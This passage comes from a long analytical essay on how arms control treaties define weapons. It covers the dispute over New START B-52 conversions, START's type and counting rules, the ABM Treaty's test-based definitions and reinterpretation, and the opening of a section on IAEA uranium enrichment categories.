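The American government maintained that its conversions complied with the treaty, and the text gives this position considerable support. The treaty required that a converted bomber be incapable of employing nuclear weapons, and the American commentary does not add that the change must be permanent. The commentary explains the later inspections of converted B-52Hs as a way to confirm that nobody had reconverted them, which would have little point if reconversion were impossible. The treaty also allowed each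 side to use its own procedures even if the other objected.

Russia also had a textual argument. According to the same commentary, a conversion procedure must allow the other side to confirm the result, and Russia said in its notification that it could not "confirm" that the weapons were incapable. An inspector could see a blocking plate and some capped wires, but these would not rule out a second route for the arming signal. This argument was stronger than Russia's complaint about reversibility, although any owner would find it hard to rule out every hidden circuit without revealing how its nuclear weapons work.

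The two governments never publicly settled the matter. TWZ notes that it is unclear what further steps the United States may have taken to meet the Russian concerns. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and did not resume, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Scappatura and Tanter point out that the suspension followed almost five years of Russian dissatisfaction with the inspection of converted bombers. But it also came a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, which was probably the more important cause.

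### How easily the Air Force could undo the work

American officials have since said openly that the conversions are easy to reverse. In Air Force Times' *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024), Brian Knight of the Air Force's B-52 programme office called restoring the bombers' nuclear capability "relatively easy". The $4.5 million would cover about 30 aircraft, at $150,000 each. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, thought the wiring was probably still in place and technicians could reinstall the missing parts. He described the conversions as a hedge against an uncertain future.

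Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that restoring the bombers would cost "a great deal of money". Knight's office would know the aircraft better, but Knight declined to describe the work. The exact cost is therefore uncertain, though it would have to be many times higher to deter the Air Force.

A low cost of reversal shows that "incapable" can describe a condition that a workshop could end fairly quickly, though it does not mean that a converted B-52H could have used a nuclear weapon while New START was in force. The American commentary on the treaty applies a stricter standard to items that an owner wrote off as damaged beyond repair, referring to financial costs high enough to make repair impractical. It gives no such measure for converted bombers. If the negotiators had set a minimum cost or time for reconversion, the two sides would at least have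 had a specific figure to argue about.

Scappatura and Tanter calculate that restoring the 30 active bombers would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52Hs from 46 to 76. Each can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the fleet's maximum load would rise from 920 missiles to 1,520. They treat this as a substantial expansion but also cite an estimate that the United States has only about 500 such missiles assigned to the B-52, all of which the existing 46 bombers could carry. Until the Air Force has more missiles, the extra aircraft would mainly let it spread the same weapons over more bombers and bases.

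### The end of the treaty

Congress prepared for reconversion before New START ended. Section 1626 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Joe Biden signed on 23 December 2024, authorises but does not require the secretary of the Air Force to restore the converted B-52s once the treaty is no longer in force. It provides for the process to begin within 30 days of expiry and finish by the end of 2029. The section leaves unclear whether the ten bombers in storage are included.

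The next year's act did not mention the converted bombers. It repeated a demand for annual briefings on the recommendations of a 2023 congressional commission, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. That commission had called for plans to return certain B-52Hs to a nuclear role and to open missile tubes on submarines. Russia had complained about how both the bombers and the tubes were converted.

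New START allowed only one extension, of five years, and the two countries had used it in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer would not have restored inspections. Donald Trump at first said that the offer sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

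Soon afterwards, the Air Force's Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could make the entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable if the president directed it to. The government had not yet announced a specific plan to do so. Gebara (2026) told Congress in April that the relationship with Russia was no longer under formal constraints. In September, the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil reported in *EUA dependem de B-52s envelhecidos enquanto Força Aérea luta* (2026) that an American campaign to get more B-52s ready to fly was also meant to expand the fleet's nuclear capacity. The report is weak evidence that reconversion has begun, because the Air Force could expand that capacity by repairing the bombers that are already nuclear-capable.

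*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement in principle does not by itself oblige the United States to keep the 30 bombers conventional.

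## Type rules, counting rules and presumptions in START

The rules on converted bombers were a small part of START's definitions, which also had to cover rockets that might not be weapons, silos that might be empty, and future bombers of unknown range. SALT II had left the criteria for new bombers to its commission, but START's negotiators tried to settle such cases in advance, with an annex of 124 definitions and a long article on how to count.

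START does not define its own subject, "strategic offensive arms", because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a definition, according to the official American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. The two sides instead listed the weapons that existed in 1991 and defined each class broadly enough to cover later replacements.

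### Type rules

A type rule applies a fact about one item to every item of the same type. Under Article III, as given in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, once a country had flight-tested or deployed one ballistic missile to deliver a weapon, all missiles of that type "shall be considered to be weapon-delivery vehicles".

Suppose a country builds 60 identical rockets, tests one as a weapon and says the other 59 are for research. Its rival can observe the test, because a long-range missile launch is hard to hide, but cannot observe what the country intends to do with the rest. Under the type rule, all 60 count as weapon-delivery vehicles because one was tested as a weapon, so the rival does not need to know what the country intends.

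The negotiators used the same approach for mobile missiles, which are harder to find than missiles in silos. An intercontinental missile counted as mobile if any missile of its type had been on, or flown from, a mobile launcher, or if its owner had declared the type mobile. The Soviet Union had SS-24s both on trains and in silos, and a spare SS-24 in a warehouse could have gone to either, so every spare counted towards a limit of 250 non-deployed mobile missiles. Spare American Peacekeepers also counted, although the United States kept all its deployed Peacekeepers in silos and had never tested one from a mobile launcher.

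A type rule that depends on a test may fail if the owner can learn what it needs from a different test. No B-2 bomber counted as a carrier of long-range nuclear cruise missiles until the United States had flight-tested such a missile from a B-2. Soviet negotiators worried that the United States could gain the nuclear capability by testing conventional cruise missiles from the aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, the United States responded with a political commitment, stating that it had no plans to equip deployed B-2s with long-range nuclear cruise missiles before testing one from the aircraft.

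Type rules also require a definition of "type". Without one, a country could lengthen a missile by a few centimetres, declare it new and start again with a clean record. START required a new type of missile to differ from each earlier type in at least one of these respects:

| Feature | Minimum difference |
|---|---|
| Number of stages, or solid or liquid propellant | Any change |
| Launch weight | 10 per cent |
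| Length of the missile without its front section, or of its first stage | 10 per cent |
| Diameter of the first stage | 5 per cent |
| Throw-weight, roughly the payload a missile can send towards its target | An increase of 21 per cent, with a 5 per cent change in first-stage length |

The American commentary on the definitions, published by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that these margins were meant to make a new type expensive by requiring substantial engineering and flight-testing before a country could claim one.

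### Counting rules

A counting rule assigns fixed contents to a container, whatever it holds. START treated every deployed launcher as containing one missile. If a country had 100 silos and removed the missiles from ten of them for repair, it still had 100 deployed missiles under the treaty. Another rule treated the ten missiles as still in their silos, as long as they stayed at the base, so that nobody counted them twice.

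The rule relied on the number of silos, which satellites could count, rather than on whether closed silos were loaded, which satellites could not detect. It also removed any benefit from claiming that silos were empty. The negotiators chose equally visible events to mark when counting began. A new silo counted once the digging and concreting were finished, or 12 months after the digging started if that came sooner, so a country could not avoid having a silo counted by leaving it slightly incomplete. A submarine's launch tubes counted from the day the submarine was launched.

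Warheads needed a more elaborate rule because they are hidden inside the nose of a missile. In START, "warhead" is a unit of account, not a physical object. The parties agreed on a number of warheads for each existing type of missile and wrote it into the treaty's data. For a new type, the number would be the most reentry vehicles (the parts that carry weapons back through the atmosphere) that its owner had flight-tested on it. If a missile made the manoeuvre for releasing a reentry vehicle during a test, that counted as one reentry vehicle even if the missile released nothing.

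An owner could have defeated this rule by testing a large missile with very few reentry vehicles and adding more later. The negotiators therefore set a minimum, based on 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms whose lightest tested reentry vehicle weighed 100 kilograms, the calculation is:

0.4 × 1,100 ÷ 100 = 4.4, rounded down to 4 warheads

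Modern missiles use about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles. The Soviet Union insisted on 40 per cent because some of its designs were less efficient and it did not want warheads they could not carry to be counted against it.

The parties accepted a large undercount for bombers. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads but could carry up to 20. Each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as 8 but could carry up to 16. This left room for 1,500 uncounted American weapons and 1,440 uncounted Soviet ones, each equal to about a quarter of the 6,000-warhead ceiling. The undercounts were probably easier to accept because they were similar in size.

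New START later dropped the agreed warhead numbers for missiles and counted the warheads actually on them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) explains. But the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, which made the counting error for bombers even larger.

### The presumption about large bombers

Under START's definition, in the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, a type of bomber is heavy if at least one bomber of that type has a range above 8,000 kilometres or is equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Unlike SALT II, START specified how to work out the range. The calculation assumes that the aircraft carries 7,500 kilograms of weapons, starts with full tanks, does not refuel, flies as economically as possible and lands with at most 5 per cent of its fuel. These assumptions settled several of the questions that had divided American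 analysts over the Backfire. To work out the range of a new Soviet bomber, a rival still needed to know how much fuel it held and how fast its engines burned it.

The negotiators therefore added a presumption based on size. If any bomber of a type had a planform area above 310 square metres, the whole type counted as heavy unless the owner gave the commission information "demonstrating to the satisfaction of the other Party" that the type met neither criterion. Planform area is the area of the aircraft's outline seen from directly above, which is roughly what a satellite photographs.

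Area is only a rough guide to range, because a larger aircraft can usually hold more fuel but may also be heavier or have engines that burn more. START therefore used area to decide which side had to prove the range. Suppose a country builds a bomber with an area of 340 square metres and a true range of 6,500 kilometres. The bomber counts as heavy until the country supplies enough data on the aircraft's fuel and engines to persuade the other side otherwise. A bomber of 250 square metres with a range of 9,000 kilometres is also heavy under the treaty, but the other side would have to prove it.

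Putting the burden of proof on the owner made sense because the owner has the design data and can release it. If the rival had to prove the range, an owner would gain by keeping the data secret. Under the presumption, an owner that kept the data secret had to count the bomber toward the limit of 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. But the rival decided whether the evidence was good enough, and it had an interest in being hard to satisfy. An owner with a large, short-range bomber might have had to reveal military secrets and still have failed to get it exempted.

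Two further provisions dealt with borderline aircraft. Bombers that were "tested, equipped, and configured exclusively for maritime operations" did not count as heavy if they had no long-range nuclear cruise missiles and were not versions of a heavy bomber already covered. The United States wanted this exemption so that it could replace its P-3 Orion patrol aircraft without the replacements counting toward the treaty's limits. The treaty also prohibited nuclear weapons on large or long-range aeroplanes that had not been built as bombers, using the same figures of 310 square metres and 8,000 kilometres, so that a country could not avoid the limits by arming an airliner.

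### Numbers and dates taken from real weapons

The negotiators based the figure of 310 square metres on the Backfire so that the presumption would apply to new bombers of about that size. The two governments repeated their SALT II dispute over the Backfire itself and again left it out in return for a Soviet declaration, which was politically but not legally binding. The Soviet Union renewed its promise not to give the aircraft intercontinental range and agreed to keep no more than 300 in its air force and 200 in its navy.

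The thresholds for heavy missiles had a similar origin. START defined an intercontinental missile as heavy if it weighed more than 106,000 kilograms at launch or had a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. Both figures come from the treaty's data for the Soviet SS-19, so the SS-19 did not count as heavy, but any missile that exceeded it on either measure did. The classification mattered because START prohibited new types of heavy missile and limited deployed ones to 154.

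START also used a cutoff date to limit the type rule. It defined an air-launched cruise missile as a cruise missile of a type that a country had flight-tested from an aircraft, or deployed on a bomber, after 31 December 1986. The United States had tested the Tomahawk, a cruise missile for ships and submarines, from an aircraft before then. Without the cutoff, that test would have made every Tomahawk count as an air-launched cruise missile under the type rule. The American side chose the end of 1986 to prevent this.

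Such thresholds are relatively easy to negotiate, because each government can check which of its weapons fall on which side. They are also easy to apply. But a 107-tonne missile is not much more dangerous than a 105-tonne one, and the early date of the Tomahawk's air tests made no difference to how it flew. The numbers came from a bargain about particular weapons, so a later negotiator could copy the method but would have little reason to copy the figures.

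### Named exclusions and declared facilities

When no general rule gave an acceptable result, the parties exempted an item by name, as they did with the Tu-142. They also made an exception for the Soviet SS-11 missile. Some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles, which would ordinarily have counted as three warheads, but the parties agreed to count only one warhead per missile because the SS-11 could not aim them separately. A new missile with the same arrangement would have counted as carrying three.

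The American exemptions were equally specific. The United States could keep up to four engineering models of silos at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, which might otherwise have counted as real silos. Six old launchers at Cape Canaveral could stay until one of them held or launched a missile covered by the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, a Soviet training site at Plesetsk could remain closer to a test range than the rules allowed, but it could have at most 12 launchers and could not be re-established once closed. These limits kept the exemptions from becoming general loopholes.

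Many sheds and workshops could store or repair a missile, so the negotiators used the word "specified" in some definitions to limit which sites the treaty covered. If the definition of a facility included this word, the treaty covered a site only if its owner had declared it. Without the word, the treaty covered any site that met the definition, and the owner had to declare it. A factory that assembled intercontinental missiles was a production facility whether or not its owner declared it, but a repair facility counted as one only if its owner declared it.

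The owner chose which workshops to declare, but an undeclared workshop could not lawfully contain any missile or other item that the treaty limited. A satellite photograph of such an item there would show a violation, and nobody had to argue about what the building was for. The rule avoided covering hundreds of ordinary workshops while giving the owner a reason to declare the ones it used for treaty-limited items.

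### New kinds of arms

All these rules and presumptions depend on knowing roughly what a future weapon will look like. START's Second Agreed Statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, covered weapons that fitted none of the definitions. If one side thought a new kind of arm "could be a new kind of strategic offensive arm", that side could raise the question in the commission.

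This provision was weak. The American commentary describes it as "included only for emphasis", since each side already had the right to raise such questions. A country that deployed a disputed weapon had to try to resolve the disagreement but did not have to delay deployment in the meantime. New kinds of arms stayed outside the limits until the parties agreed otherwise, so a slow resolution helped the owner. The rule for large bombers had the opposite effect, because it counted the aircraft until the parties agreed otherwise.

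The parties also disagreed about what the clause covered. Both accepted that it applied to any new kind of nuclear weapon comparable to those in the treaty. The United States held that a future non-nuclear system could never be a new kind of strategic offensive arm, but the Soviet Union did not accept this. The question might have arisen over boost-glide vehicles, which are launched by rocket and then glide through the atmosphere. The parties agreed that these were not air-to-surface ballistic missiles, which START prohibited. According to the American commentary, they might be new kinds of arms, depending on their characteristics.

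### What the detail cost

The rules let the two governments agree on totals without first agreeing on what was inside each silo or bomber. Data from September 1990 attributed 10,563 warheads to the United States and 10,271 to the Soviet Union, though neither figure was a count of actual weapons. An inspector or photographic analyst could usually apply a rule to an item without knowing its owner's plans.

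In exchange, the negotiators had to do much more of the arguing beforehand. The treaty came with nine associated documents, including the annex of definitions and an annex of 38 agreed statements. It also came with seven legally binding letters and 32 further statements. Each general rule gave both governments a reason to look for weapons of their own that it would cover by accident and bargain to exempt them.

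The detailed definitions also tied START to the forces of 1991. The treaty defined road-mobile and rail-mobile launchers separately because the Soviet Union had both. By the time of New START, Russia had retired its missile trains, and the negotiators wrote a single definition of mobile launchers. The New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* argues that this definition would have missed an empty launcher on a railcar, because a railcar does not propel itself. A definition based on current equipment can therefore fail to cover a revived design as well as a new one.

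The START negotiators wrote a general definition of support equipment, such as the vehicles that load missiles, and added a joint statement with agreed examples. They chose this over a complete list because a list might omit existing items and would not cover new ones. The definition and examples are also shorter than a complete list, but they leave more room for argument about anything not among the examples.

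### The SS-N-23

Even a precise definition could fail when the two sides described the same machine differently. START limited the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 tonnes and had two rules for calculating it. The first applied to missiles whose final stage released the reentry vehicles itself, and the second to all other missiles, including those that released them from a separate dispensing mechanism. The Americans believed that both sides had written the first rule with the SS-N-23, a Soviet submarine-launched missile, in mind.

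Late in the talks, Soviet negotiators said that the SS-N-23 did not belong there. Its last rocket engine dropped away before the missile began releasing reentry vehicles, and they argued that this engine was the final stage and the rest was a dispensing mechanism. The Americans replied that the discarded part was little more than a nozzle and a combustion chamber and did not meet the treaty's definition of a stage. The Soviet reading gave the missile a lower throw-weight, which helped the Soviet Union because it had to cut its total throw-weight by almost half.

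The United States accepted the Soviet figure as part of a wider settlement on throw-weight. On 29 July 1991, two days before the signing, it formally stated that it still rejected the Soviet description of the missile and reserved the right to challenge the same calculation for any new or modified missile of similar design. The Soviet Union restated its own view. The parties could agree on the figure without agreeing on the description because the SS-N-23 was an existing missile, and the treaty needed only a number for it. A new missile of the same design would have reopened the argument, and each government could have cited its own statement.

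## The ABM Treaty: defining missile defences by how they are tested

Under START, a single flight test could determine how a whole type of missile was counted. American and Soviet negotiators had used the same idea two decades earlier in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it entered into force on 3 October.

An ABM system shoots down incoming nuclear missiles or their warheads. Both governments expected that if one built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty therefore prohibited nationwide defences and allowed each side two local ones, each with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles. A protocol of 3 July 1974 reduced the limit to one local defence per side.

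The ABM Treaty did not limit defences against aircraft, although these also use interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1963 the Soviet Union had begun building what Americans called the Tallinn system, and American analysts disagreed about whether it could stop missiles as well as aircraft. They eventually agreed that it had little ability to stop missiles, but during the treaty talks American officials still worried that the Soviet Union could upgrade it. If either side could turn its air defences into missile defences, it could get around the limit on ABM sites.

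### A definition by function

Article II, in the text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, defines an ABM system by its function, as any system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements" in flight. It then describes such a system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

Under the treaty, a missile or radar counts as an ABM component if its owner constructed and deployed it for an ABM role, which is a test of purpose. It also counts if it is "of a type tested in an ABM mode", whatever its owner built it for. If the Soviet Union had tested one air-defence missile in an ABM mode, every missile of that type would have become an ABM interceptor under the treaty, and any deployed outside the permitted sites would have violated it.

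Under Article VI, neither side could give its non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", or test them in an ABM mode. The ban on capabilities addresses the real danger but is hard to apply. A country might improve an air-defence missile to intercept faster aircraft and thereby give it some ability against warheads, and its rival would have no direct way to measure that ability. The ban on testing is narrower, but the rival can watch tests.

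### What counted as a test

The treaty does not state why it relies on tests, but the reason was probably verification. Article XII provides only for national technical means, so neither side could inspect the other's interceptors. But a full ABM test involves launching a target missile, flying an interceptor towards it and operating radars, usually at a known site. The American ranges were at White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet one was near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. According to *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the Soviet delegation accepted that national means could identify the ranges. A ban on tests also has a direct military effect, because few governments would rely on a missile defence they had never tried against a realistic target.

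The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode". On 7 April 1972 the American delegation listed events that it would treat as such a test:

| Item | Examples of a test "in an ABM mode" |
|---|---|
| Launcher | It launches an ABM interceptor |
| Interceptor missile | It flies against a target on a strategic missile's path, climbs to a height that air defence does not require, or flies in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range |
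| Radar | It measures such a target during reentry, or takes measurements in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range |

In a unilateral statement that did not bind the Soviet Union, the United States excluded tests conducted before the treaty's signature and radars used for range safety or measurement. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* recounts that John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate in the same year that the upper limit for non-ABM tests was a target speed of 2 kilometres per second and an interception height of 40 kilometres. The United States later used these figures only to decide which of its tests needed closer legal review.

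On 1 November 1978, in the Standing Consultative Commission, the two countries initialled an agreed statement on the phrase "tested in an ABM mode". Its text was still classified in 2000, but *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978), the American commissioner's account, reports that the parties agreed the phrase did not cover radars built and used only as instruments for weapons tests.

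To keep this exemption from hiding a real ABM radar, they restricted where the instruments could be located. A phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, could have a "potential" above three million only at an ABM test range. Potential is a radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, so a radar that emits an average of 30,000 watts through a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. The number came from the treaty's original agreed statements, which assigned it to the smaller of two large American radars under construction in North Dakota.

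The parties also agreed that if a long-range missile on a practice flight happened to cross the beam of a radar watching for aircraft, this alone would not count as tracking the missile or give either side grounds to allege an ABM test. The rule protected ordinary radars from false accusations, but an observer might struggle to tell whether a radar had tracked a missile or only been pointing in its direction. The commission was to discuss doubtful cases.

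Air-defence equipment at the ABM ranges caused a similar difficulty, because an outsider could not tell whether a radar running during an ABM test was part of the test. In June 1985 the Standing Consultative Commission (1985) agreed that neither side would launch ABM interceptors from a test range, or strategic missiles towards it, while air-defence components were operating there. This was simpler than defining when a radar was taking part in a test.

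### "Other physical principles"

By 1972 the United States was doing secret research on lasers that might destroy missiles. A laser weapon needs no interceptor or launcher, so the treaty's list of components did not describe it. The State Department (1972) nevertheless told Nixon that the treaty would bar both countries from deploying such a weapon. It reasoned that Article II defines an ABM system by function, and Article III prohibits all deployments except specified numbers of interceptors, launchers and radars. New devices could assist these components but not replace them.

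Agreed Statement D covered ABM systems "based on other physical principles" that might be "created in the future", with components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars. To "insure fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy ABM systems" except as Article III allowed, it made "specific limitations on such systems and their components" subject to discussion in the commission and to agreement as an amendment to the treaty. The parties therefore could not deploy a new defence until they agreed, whereas START's later clause on new kinds of arms left a disputed weapon unrestricted in the meantime.

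Statement D did not mention limits on development or testing, but Article V prohibited developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. The treaty did not expressly state whether this ban covered a laser in orbit. The question became urgent after Ronald Reagan called for a nationwide missile defence in March 1983, because the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, included space-based weapons.

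On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, went on a television talk show and announced a new interpretation of the treaty, based on an analysis by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. The new interpretation became known as the broad reading, and the earlier one as the traditional or narrow reading.

| Activity | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
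| Developing and testing a fixed laser on land | Allowed, with testing at agreed ranges | Allowed |
| Developing and testing a laser in space | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Deploying either | Prohibited unless the parties amend the treaty | Prohibited until the parties agree on limits |

### The arguments over the two readings

The best argument for the broad reading is that the traditional one seems to make Statement D unnecessary, because if Article II already covered lasers, Article III already prohibited their deployment. Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee made this argument in findings published by McConnell (1987) in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*. Lawyers usually prefer a reading that gives every clause some effect. Statement D also refers to systems that have been "created", which suggests that development could go ahead.

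The staff found support in the negotiations, reporting that the Soviet delegation accepted the word "currently" only after the Americans assured it that the parties would settle limits on future systems outside Article II. On this account, the parties settled those limits in Statement D, which restricted only deployment.

Defenders of the traditional reading could use the argument from redundancy against their opponents. If Article II covered only the three listed components, the word "currently" had no purpose. Statement D also calls the future devices "ABM systems" and "components", the same terms Article V uses for what the parties may not develop or test in space, so it would be odd for a laser to count as an ABM system in Statement D but not in Article V.

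They also explained the word "created" by pointing out that the treaty allowed each side to develop and test fixed, land-based systems at its ranges, so a new kind of system could lawfully come into existence there. Statement D made the ban on deploying such a system explicit. It also separated prohibited devices from permitted aids according to whether a device could substitute for a listed component. The negotiators had agreed on Statement D before they finished Article III, so the statement was not redundant when they wrote it.

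The American record of the talks also favours the traditional reading. According to that record, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed at a meeting on 15 September 1971 that the draft of Article V covered "any type of present or future components". Sofaer replied that the phrase could mean improved interceptors and radars, but "any type" is hard to read so narrowly. Raymond Garthoff, who had proposed the word "currently", argued against the reinterpretation in *Policy versus the law* (1987). The assurance about settling matters elsewhere had concerned whether to ban all deployment of future systems. Article II could not impose such a ban because it contained only definitions.

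The traditional reading fits the text and the record better. The broad reading also has an unclear boundary, because the treaty does not define "other physical principles". A laser clearly qualifies, but a rocket that flies into a missile arguably works on the same principles as a 1972 interceptor. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, a 1987 paper in favour of the broad reading, objected that the traditional one also prevented realistic tests of space-based rockets, but the broad reading might not have freed them from Article V either.

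The Reagan administration said its interpretation was fully justified but that it would keep its tests within the traditional interpretation for the time being. In late 1987 Congress barred tests that went beyond the traditional interpretation. The Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

### The demarcation numbers of 1997

Clinton's officials then faced a dispute over ordinary interceptors. Iraq's missile attacks during the 1991 Gulf War had increased American interest in theatre missile defences, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty did not restrict these defences unless they could counter "strategic" missiles, a word it did not define. Both sides understood the word to include the missiles limited by a companion agreement of 1972, including the Soviet SS-N-5, a submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres.

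By the 1990s the two countries had retired their older, short-range submarine missiles, but China had a theatre missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 kilometres. If 1,400 kilometres remained the threshold, a defence against the CSS-2 would count as an ABM system even if it had little chance of intercepting a modern intercontinental missile.

The United States proposed that the treaty count an interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The CSS-2 missile reportedly reaches about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 kilometres per second. Russia objected to the word "demonstrated", because an American interceptor might be able to stop Russian missiles without ever having been tested against a target that fast. It wanted to count every interceptor faster than 3 kilometres per second. That limit would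 have stopped the US Navy's programme, whose options had speeds of 4 kilometres per second or more, but not the army's, whose planned interceptor reportedly had a speed of about 2.8.

The talks took nearly four years, according to Cerniello of the Arms Control Association. In New York on 26 September 1997, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements that divided interceptors by speed.

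| Interceptor's speed in tests | Fastest target allowed | Longest target range allowed | Status under Article VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km/s | 5 km/s | 3,500 km | Automatically compliant |
| Above 3 km/s | 5 km/s | 3,500 km | Each country judges its own system |

The two limits on targets overlap, since a missile needs a speed of roughly 5 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres. But the speed limit also ruled out firing a target steeply upwards so that it came down very fast a short distance away.

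The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) judged slower interceptors by three measurements from tests instead of by their capability. If a country tested an interceptor at 2.8 kilometres per second against a target with a speed of 4.8 kilometres per second and a range of 3,000 kilometres, the interceptor complied, even if a rival's engineers calculated that it might hit a faster target. To stop countries from labelling fast interceptor flights as something else, an attached understanding counted all launches of a missile as interceptor launches if a country had tested that missile "even once" against a ballistic target.

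Countries could still build interceptors faster than the dividing line of 3 kilometres per second. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) set the same limits on targets for these and prohibited interceptors based in space, but following these rules did not guarantee compliance. Each country still had to apply the 1978 criteria to its own system. The Clinton administration maintained that Russia had no veto, while some Russian observers thought that both countries had to agree before the United States could deploy faster interceptors. The numerical limits therefore settled the easier cases, but the navy's interceptors remained under the 1978 criteria.

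The agreements never entered into force. Clinton had promised to submit them to the Senate after the Russian parliament approved START II, a treaty on further nuclear cuts. It did so in April 2000, but Clinton never submitted them. Many Republicans opposed the agreements because they wanted a nationwide defence and saw the ABM Treaty as outdated. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV required, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

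### The wording, the tests and the numbers

The word "currently" let the drafters name existing equipment without limiting the definition to it. But it was a weak basis for such an important rule, and the Americans had originally asked for clearer wording. Their draft of August 1971 covered interceptors, launchers, radars and "other devices to perform the functions of these components". The Soviet side replaced this in Article V with the general phrase "ABM systems and their components", and Karpov argued that the longer wording was unnecessary. The Americans accepted a spoken assurance instead of explicit text, and 14 years later their own government disputed what the assurance had meant. A sentence stating that the list was illustrative and that every obligation applied to future components would have made it much harder for Sofaer to dispute this.

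Tests are good evidence that a capability exists, but their absence is weaker evidence that it does not. How much weaker depends on how far an owner would trust an untested system. Russia objected in the 1990s that the United States might trust its interceptors beyond what it had tested. Tests can also mislead when permitted and prohibited equipment share a test range, which is why the parties kept returning to radars.

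A numerical threshold makes a test easier to judge, but someone still has to choose the number. Five kilometres per second was a reasonable choice because it fell between the fastest theatre missile that concerned the Americans and the slowest modern strategic one. The old figure of 1,400 kilometres no longer marked such a gap once the SS-N-5 was gone and theatre missiles flew further. The 1997 figures would also have needed revision if another country had built a theatre missile that reached 6 kilometres per second.

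## Uranium enrichment levels in nuclear safeguards and the Iran deal

Under the ABM Treaty, each side had to judge the other's interceptors by the tests it could observe. Uranium is easier to classify, because an inspector can take a sample and measure its enrichment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It classifies uranium as low enriched if less than 20 per cent of it is the isotope uranium-235, and as highly enriched if the share is 20 per cent or more.

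This enrichment threshold alone is a poor guide to how close a country is to a bomb. The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers capped enrichment at a much lower level and also limited Iran's uranium stockpile, centrifuges and nuclear sites.

### One plant for fuel and weapons

Natural uranium contains about 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the percentage of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel at 3 to 5 per cent, while weapon-grade uranium is typically above 90 per cent.

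In a centrifuge plant, operators turn uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it very fast inside tall cylinders. Molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier and drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge changes the mixture very little, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. Each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. Enriched uranium comes out at one end and depleted uranium, known as tails, at the other.

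A country that has enriched uranium for reactor fuel in centrifuges can enrich it further by running it through centrifuges again. A plant that makes reactor fuel already has the machines for making weapon material, unlike a bomber converted into a tanker, which can no longer carry bombs. Safeguards therefore depend heavily on measuring the uranium itself.

### The IAEA's categories

The IAEA separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent, based on a judgement about what people could do with the material. Uranium below 20 per cent is "indirect use" material, which nobody can make into a nuclear explosive without first enriching it further or turning it into another element in a reactor. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, Brown and Glaser's history of the limit, quotes this definition.

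The agency also measures quantity. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium.

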